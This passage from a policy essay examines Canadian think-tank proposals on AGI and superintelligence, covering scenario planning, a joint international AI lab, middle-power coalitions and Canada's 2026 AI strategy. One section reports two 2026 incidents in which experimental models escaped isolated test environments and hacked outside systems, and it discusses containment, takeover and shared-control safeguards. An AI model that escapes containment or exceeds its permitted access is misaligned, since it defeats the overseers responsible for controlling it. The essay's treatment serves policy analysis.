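Cass-Beggs and da Mota also suggest agreed procedures for "scaled and predictable sabotage and retaliation", so that a state could disrupt a rival's AI project without starting a full war. This borrows from nuclear deterrence, where each side holds back because it expects retaliation. The proposal could itself be dangerous. One participant warned in the closing session that mutual assured destruction without discussion "is just mutual destruction".

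The report includes policies regardless of whether any government would currently accept them. It notes that the limits of acceptable policy can shift quickly in a crisis, as they did during COVID-19 and after Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. This is a reasonable way to compile a list of options, but officials with a limited budget also need to know what to do first, and the report's long lists offer little help with that.

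### Testing the 5% argument

Cass-Beggs and da Mota argue that even a 5% chance of AGI or ASI within five years calls for a plan, so nobody has to settle the dispute about timelines first. An official who puts the chance at only 2% should still want one.

But 5% is only the chance that the technology arrives. To judge a policy, a government also needs to know how likely ASI is to cause a disaster and how much the policy would reduce that danger. Suppose, for illustration, that ASI has a 5% chance of arriving and would then have a 10% chance of killing everyone, and that a Canadian policy would lower this danger by one part in a thousand. The policy would reduce the risk of extinction by 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.001, or 1 in 200,000. Canada has about 40 million people, so the policy would save an expected 200 lives there, and far more worldwide.

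On these numbers, even a fairly expensive policy could be worthwhile. But the result depends heavily on the last figure. If the United States and China ignore Canada's actions, the policy may save nobody. Canada has few ways of its own to influence the most dangerous projects, so the 5% argument supports diplomacy only if other states might respond to it.

The argument also gives no way to rank AI against other dangers. Pandemics and nuclear war are unlikely in any given year but could kill enormous numbers of people, so by the same reasoning governments must prepare for them too. To divide money among these dangers, a finance ministry would have to compare how much an additional dollar reduces each risk, which Cass-Beggs and da Mota do not attempt.

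### The scenarios and later events

One part of Precarious Precipice came true about four years early. METR's test results, published by Kinniment and colleagues in November 2026, show that the best public models have a 50% success rate on tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, or more than three working days. The figure was about one hour in March 2025, when the workshop took place.

METR's harder tasks have checkable answers, and in the scenario, AI is also strongest at such tasks. But a system that fails half the time still needs close supervision, and METR's measurements do not test what the scenario says about robots or job losses. The pace of progress is perhaps more important than the current level. METR found that the length of tasks AI can complete is doubling every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold each year. If that continued, public models would complete tasks of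 about 270 hours by late 2027. Precarious Precipice can therefore be right about 2030 only if progress soon slows sharply.

The AI Stall scenario has held up less well, because a table in the report describes AI in 2030 as similar to AI in 2025, which events have already ruled out. The scenario's description starts from 2026 instead, so a stall from the present level remains possible.

None of the three ASI scenarios has come true. In *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI They Cannot Access*, Bello (2026) wrote in October that current systems had not yet reached superintelligence, and that companies often don't release their most capable models. Measurements of public models may therefore understate how capable the most advanced AI is, and the Canadian government could learn of a breakthrough late.

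Bello also points out that an American executive order of 29 September 2026 defines "super intelligence" to cover all AI, so the term no longer marks a threshold at which stricter rules might begin. Cass-Beggs and da Mota want scientists to define the capability levels above which a system would need authorisation. An agreement would now have to specify those levels by what a system can do, because the United States could read "super intelligence" to mean any AI.

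The flyingpenguin post argues that Hyperpower has in a sense already happened, citing Pentagon contracts of $200 million each for Anthropic, Google and xAI and the weakening of the agencies that should oversee such companies. The post overstates the resemblance, since three companies with similar contracts are still competitors and none has an unbeatable lead. But it is a fair criticism that a scenario built around ASI can distract officials from companies gaining influence over government well before ASI exists.

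Intelligence agencies have become more worried about the nearer dangers. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, urged organisations to strengthen their cyber defences against AI-powered attacks (Nichols, *Five Eyes alliance warns of potential AI-powered cyber threat "crises"*, 2026). On 5 December the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, told the Doha Forum that AI carried "potentially catastrophic risks" and that the world should expect broad cyber disruption (Associated Press, *British spy chief warns of AI's 'catastrophic risks' and cyber disruption ahead*, 2026). Better cyber defence is on the "no regrets" list, but agencies had good reason to recommend it without the workshop.

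The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports a survey of American national security professionals, a larger group than the 30 people in Ottawa. The survey was supported by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. A majority of respondents put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above what they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership. In the full results, *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026), 72% ranked misuse by adversaries among the top three threats, a higher share than for any other threat. The Ottawa group was therefore not alone in its concern about catastrophe, but the survey respondents' leading worry was closer to AI Stall than to Rogue ASI.

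### The response in Ottawa

It is unclear whether the Canadian government has replied to the report. Its foresight office, Policy Horizons Canada, supplied facilitators for two of the workshop's groups and published four AI scenarios of its own in *Foresight on AI* in February 2026. Some officials are thinking about long-term AI risks, but their interest doesn't show that the workshop changed any policy.

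The national AI strategy, which Prime Minister Mark Carney launched on 4 June 2026, is a better test. The Government of Canada's *Minister Solomon highlights Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) describes security and safety as paramount in the strategy. *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* itself promises $50 million for the Canadian AI Safety Institute and cooperation with leading AI companies against cyber and national security threats from advanced systems. It does not mention AGI, superintelligence or the workshop. It aims to raise the share of businesses using AI from 12% to 60% by 2034 and gives one regional adoption programme $500 million, ten times the safety institute's amount. These priorities fit the AI Stall scenario much better than the other four.

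Da Mota, by then at the Canadian Shield Institute, criticised the strategy that August in an expert forum. In *What security benefits or risks should the Government of Canada consider*, he argues that Ottawa treats sovereignty as a matter of owning chips and data centres, when the greater danger is that AI will erode trusted knowledge and human judgement. He warns that Canada could rely on AI too much or too little, which is the same dilemma as in Precarious Precipice, but he does not mention ASI.

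Balkan Devlen of the Montreal Institute for Global Security argued for ASI planning in the same forum. He cited the Ottawa workshop and wanted the strategy to treat loss of control, concentrated power, great-power war and catastrophic misuse as Canadian security interests, with a mandate and a budget. He also answered the objection that Canada needn't plan for AGI because it won't build it, arguing that such a country has all the more reason to influence the rules while it still can. Devlen wrote that the exercise had concluded that governments must prepare now. That makes the finding sound more official than it is, because the Privy Council Office co-hosted the workshop but did not write the report.

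AI minister Evan Solomon came closest to addressing the worst scenario in September 2026, when someone at a Montreal conference asked him whether AI posed an existential risk. He did not answer directly but said, "We take all the risks seriously," and pointed to the safety institute's $50 million, according to The Canadian Press' *Why are we talking about an existential threat from AI?* (2026).

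## A joint AI laboratory, a coalition of middle powers and Canada's role, 2024 to 2026

American and Chinese companies lead AI development, so Canada and most other states have no direct say in whether anyone builds ASI. Since 2024 Cass-Beggs and his co-authors have suggested that these states could build up their own expertise, form coalitions, and design institutions that the United States and China might join later. The most ambitious of these institutions is the joint lab.

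### Poorer countries and their leverage

CIGI's 2024 paper on the Global South has five authors, including Cass-Beggs. The lead authors, Cecil Abungu and Marie Victoire Iradukunda, were graduate students at Cambridge and Harvard. They wrote about "highly capable AI", meaning systems that do economically valuable work at least as well as people, and expected it within five to ten years.

Their most developed argument is economic. Many poorer countries compete by offering cheap labour. If AI can do telemarketing and IT support for even less, companies in rich countries have no reason to send that work abroad, and better robots could later bring factories home too. The poorer countries would lose export income while the owners of AI elsewhere collected the gains. Abungu, Iradukunda and their co-authors also fear deadlier wars, lasting dictatorships, mass manipulation and AI systems with Western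 values crowding out local cultures.

They add that a misaligned system might kill enormous numbers of people, possibly everyone. Extinction would be no worse for Kenya than for Canada, but they think mass death would be especially unjust for people who neither built the technology nor gained much from it.

National laws offer limited protection, because people can get around a block with a virtual private network and the data centres may be in another country. So the paper recommends that governments act while the technology is still in development, by appointing expert groups specifically on highly capable AI, addressing its risks in national and regional policy, and forming coalitions to press AI companies and Western governments. The coalitions matter most, since an expert group in Nairobi can't change what a company builds in California. But the paper recommends pressing them only through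 diplomacy and international forums, and it is unclear why the companies would listen.

Another CIGI paper from 2024, *Philanthropy’s Urgent Opportunity to Create the Interim International AI Institution* (Harris and Deb 2024), proposes that charitable foundations set up an international AI body immediately, without waiting for governments to agree on one. The body would bring experts together, develop good practice and help governments avoid incompatible rules. Harris is a senior fellow at CIGI, and Deb works for the philanthropic organisation Omidyar Network. The Initiative does not appear to have produced the paper, as the credits name no one from it. Foundations could start such a body faster than a treaty conference could, but they couldn't give it authority over any company or state.

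### A safety institute for Canada

The Initiative's requests to Ottawa were more modest. In *A Welcome Voice for Canada on the Future of AI*, Cass-Beggs called for a new institute and a counterpart inside government, both in time to help Canada prepare to lead the G7 in 2025.

The federal government launched the Canadian AI Safety Institute in November 2024, with $50 million over five years. CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, runs the research that outside scientists propose, and the National Research Council runs projects on the government's own priorities. After the launch, da Mota and Cass-Beggs wrote that Canada also had the capacity to build the infrastructure needed to lead on safe AI.

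Ottawa therefore had its institute in time for the G7 year. But the institute does research and has no power to license or stop a model. If there is a negotiation, it could give Canadian diplomats technical advice.

### A design for the joint lab

In the 2024 treaty proposal, a joint laboratory would build the AI systems that are too risky for companies but not risky enough to prohibit. Cass-Beggs and colleagues returned to this idea in an October 2025 paper on how the laboratory could be designed if governments became willing to cooperate on that scale. The paper ends with the proposal's limits and the questions that need more research.

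They compare the joint lab with an "AGI Manhattan Project", in which one government takes over its country's AI effort and tries to build AGI first. A national project is easier to start because a single government gives the orders, but every other state has to trust that government, race it or sabotage it. A joint lab gives other states a share in the project, but it makes decisions more slowly and has more people who could leak its secrets.

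The proposal for the lab's governance draws on Biosafety Level 4 laboratories, the sealed facilities where scientists handle pathogens such as Ebola. Few people may enter, and they must follow strict procedures while working and when leaving. An AI lab could adopt many of these controls, including physical isolation and advance approval of dangerous experiments.

The comparison is limited because an advanced AI system, unlike a virus, might plan its escape. Just Security's *A Rule-of-Law Model for Governing AI Risks* describes two incidents in 2026 in which experimental models, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, got out of their isolated test environments and hacked into outside systems. These models were far from superintelligent, so a lab that built stronger systems would need much better containment than the companies had.

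Biosafety is also a better precedent for containing something dangerous than for sharing it, since individual countries run their own high-containment laboratories. As Just Security points out, no binding treaty sets safety rules for these laboratories, but states have widely adopted the World Health Organization's standards in national law and guidance. This suggests that common containment standards for every company and government working on the most advanced AI could be a cheaper alternative to a joint lab, though the companies and governments would still be racing each other.

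Cass-Beggs and colleagues also consider how the lab should protect its research from theft and leaks, and how it should recognise and respond to threats to global security. Theft is especially serious with AI because a thief who copies a model's files has the whole model, and the lab may not notice the theft.

This makes it difficult to decide how to share the lab's results. Members could share a new vaccine or battery design without weakening security much. If each government received a copy of the model itself, there would be more places to steal it from as membership grew, and any government could use its copy as it liked.

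Deciding who should join is just as difficult. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, compares several arrangements in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*. A project under the United Nations would be more legitimate and more likely to include China, but it could stall in the Security Council and would require more concessions to authoritarian states. A smaller group of countries could start more easily, but leaving China out could lead to a race or even a conflict. The paper prefers an international project to the other feasible options, though without much confidence. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), which collects this work, describes most of it as part of a line of research that the organisation doesn't plan to continue.

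### Shared control as protection against a takeover

A footnote in the scenarios report contains what may be the best argument for a joint lab. Cass-Beggs and da Mota argue that checks and balances may fail even in a well-established democracy if one faction gains control of both the army and the most powerful AI. Judges and legislators could object, but they would have no force with which to stop that faction.

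Cass-Beggs and da Mota suggest that the only checks that could withstand this may be ones that rest on real divisions of military power. An organisation that includes rival military superpowers would control the ASI, and each superpower could threaten to retaliate if another tried to seize it. On this view, even citizens of a democracy might be safer with the ASI under international control than under their own government's. They add that the organisation would need protection against takeover by a small international faction.

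This partly answers the worry that a single laboratory would concentrate power, because no single government could command it. But the same report assumes that whoever controls an ASI has "effective omnipotence" over everyone who doesn't, so the threat of retaliation would be empty once someone had seized the system. The members would have to prevent a seizure or stop it within hours. They might, for example, require codes from several governments to run the system and build the data centre where each member could disable it. Even then, a false report of a takeover could start the war that the arrangement was supposed to prevent.

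The scenarios report lists joint control of a single ASI as one version of its Hyperpower scenario, but none of the seven groups whose discussions it summarises chose that version. It would have been a useful test, because the officials who strongly feared a Chinese ASI could have said whether they would accept one that China only partly controlled.

The argument also leaves little for Canada to do inside the lab. The military superpowers supply the deterrence, and a Canadian threat of retaliation would add almost nothing. A lab run only by middle powers would lack the balance between superpowers that the argument depends on.

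### Would a joint lab slow the race?

In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, an essay first published by Lawfare, Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue for a similar institution on different grounds. They note that a developer can share a finished model at almost no cost. In their view, if the United States and China always shared their best models, neither could gain a decisive military advantage by being ahead, so neither would have a reason to race for domination.

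A promise to share would not be credible on its own, because either country could hand over an inferior model and keep a better one secret. Goldstein and Salib therefore want the two countries to create a joint lab and keep it ahead of every other project, so that neither would gain anything by keeping a weaker model secret.

The hard part of the plan is keeping the joint lab ahead. If both governments have the lab's model, a secret national project can start from it and needs only a small improvement to take the lead. A small lead matters little when progress is slow, but a few months could be decisive if AI is accelerating AI research. This makes the plan weakest in the scenarios of fast progress that worry the Initiative most.

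It also differs from the shared control that Cass-Beggs and da Mota have in mind. If Washington and Beijing each had the best model, neither could easily dominate the other, but either could use it against its own citizens. Joint control of a single system would guard against both dangers if neither government could run it alone.

Neither arrangement would necessarily slow AI progress, and two governments that pooled their chips and researchers might well go faster. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, a 2023 proposal, addresses this by giving one laboratory a monopoly on advanced AI. It would prohibit such work everywhere else and distribute the benefits among member countries. Without competitors, the lab could take its time. The Initiative's 2024 proposal works in much the same way for its riskier permitted systems. In both proposals, the prohibition would slow progress, and the joint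 lab would make the prohibition easier to accept because states that give up their own projects still get a share of the results.

If middle powers built a lab without such a prohibition, it would be one more competitor. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Adrien Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) want mid-sized economies to combine their resources and develop advanced AI together, mainly to avoid dependence on the United States and China.

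According to the *Blueprint*, the United States had AI computing power equal to 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips in October 2025, and China had 231,000. The other six G7 countries together had 79,000, about 7% of the American total. If five American companies divided the American total equally, each would have about 216,000, nearly three times the six countries' combined total. Countries outside the G7 could add more, and governments could buy chips, but a middle-power lab would probably still start too far behind to change the pace of the AI race. It might still be worth having, because people who have trained large models are better at checking what others say about theirs.

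A joint lab would slow the race only if the United States and China both joined and rival projects stopped, so it cannot substitute for an agreement between the two countries.

### The coalition in 2025 and 2026

Much of the public case for a middle-power coalition has come from people outside the Initiative. Yoshua Bengio, the Montreal computer scientist who leads the International AI Safety Report and co-wrote the *Blueprint*, told a conference in the city in October 2025 that Canada was "too small by itself to have an influence" and should form partnerships with other countries. *Bengio says Canada can’t go it alone* (Hemmadi, 2025) reports that he wanted these countries to build AI together as well as regulate it, and thought it a "huge mistake" to conclude that they were too late.

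At Davos in January 2026, Carney urged middle powers to act together against great-power rivalry. The speech was about the international order in general, but Canadian advocates of AI safety have drawn on it since.

According to Republic World, Cass-Beggs said at the AI Impact Summit in India on 16 February that the whole world might have an interest in waiting to build artificial superintelligence until people could be sure of controlling it. A coalition would then have to convince the United States and China that waiting was in their interest too.

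After the scenarios report came out, he gave a talk in Toronto on a coalition of "willing middle powers and others". The host, Trajectory Labs, lists 57 attendees on its event page, *International Coalition on Superintelligence Risks*. According to the page, Canada lacks direct influence over the AI developments that may affect it most but can still help lead an effort against the worst risks. Participants were to spend much of the evening discussing Canada's interests and points of leverage, which suggests that the question of leverage was still open.

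The problem also came up at the June meeting in the British High Commission in Ottawa, where one policy adviser said that if Carney called for a pause in AI development, "nothing would happen", because Canada lacked the chips to back such a demand. The adviser saw this as a reason to build a coalition. Another speaker had met staff at leading AI companies in California who distrusted the American government and wanted middle powers to step in. BetaKit's account doesn't mention the Initiative, and because the meeting followed the Chatham House Rule, it is unclear whether anyone from the Initiative attended.

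At the G7 summit the same week, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a coalition under American leadership, and Carney reportedly agreed that the United States could lead one. People at the Ottawa meeting wanted something quite different, an authority separate from both superpowers. An American-led group would include the government with the most power over the leading companies, but it would have great difficulty restraining that government.

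### Ottawa's position

Canada's June 2026 AI strategy, "AI for All", does not settle which kind of coalition the country wants. Just Security praises Canada for requiring its officials to follow published rules when they use automated decision-making. For companies, however, the strategy names no clear oversight authority and relies on voluntary compliance. AI minister Evan Solomon had said in October 2025 that he would not bring back the previous government's AI bill, and that Canada would take a middle course between the American and European approaches.

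That course became harder to follow in September. The heads of some of the largest AI companies called for action on AI's dangers, and President Trump vehemently opposed it, according to The Canadian Press' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026). Asked about existential risk that month, Solomon avoided taking a side.

In October, Bello urged Canada and the European Union to use their Montreal summit to demand information about the powerful models that companies have not released. This would be a sensible first task for a coalition, because it is a much smaller request than a halt and any later agreement on ASI would need the same information.

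Even small requests may meet resistance. Bello reports that Washington had been pressing its partners to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and that the International Monetary Fund's steering committee then used the phrase "advanced intelligence technologies" in a statement. If governments are this careful with Washington over a name, they may hesitate even more to demand access to American companies' secrets.

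### Deployment, or preparing for an agreement

One objection to the effort is that middle powers should concentrate on using AI well. A country can gain from AI in its hospitals and factories no matter who invented it, and its government controls the relevant policies, such as training and procurement. Influence over ASI is much less certain, and Canada could lose trade or access to the best models in a quarrel with Washington. The spending in Canada's strategy mostly follows this reasoning.

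This is a good argument for putting most of the money into adoption, but not for leaving out diplomacy, which costs little by comparison. Successful adoption would not protect Canada from an uncontrollable ASI built elsewhere, and a country that depended heavily on American models would find it harder to object to how American companies built the next ones.

Just Security's essay is more pessimistic, saying that middle powers have little control over the risk from AGI. But it also calls for an eventual comprehensive treaty and treats AGI as the risk that should be central to AI governance. It differs from the Initiative mainly on what middle powers should do in the meantime, and recommends that more of them copy Canada's rule-bound approach at home.

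Cass-Beggs and da Mota reply that when the leading powers are unwilling to cooperate, other governments should lay the foundations for agreements that those powers could join later. A coalition could draft a treaty, define the capabilities that would require authorisation, and test ways to verify compliance, none of which requires a frontier model. If an accident then persuaded the United States and China to cooperate, negotiators could build on that work.

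Some evidence suggests that opinion can shift. In July 2026, according to Just Security, leading scientists at the largest American AI companies and 1,300 other people asked the United States government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing AI development. Their request roughly matches the preparatory work that a coalition could begin.

Canada tried something similar in 1997, when it hosted the signing of a treaty banning anti-personnel landmines that a group of willing states had negotiated without waiting for the great powers. The United States, China and Russia have never joined, but the treaty still did a great deal of good because each country that gave up its mines made some places safer. An ASI treaty without the United States and China would not work that way, since most of its members would be giving up something they were never going to build.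 Signatures from middle powers would therefore matter much less than a verification method that both American and Chinese inspectors were prepared to use.
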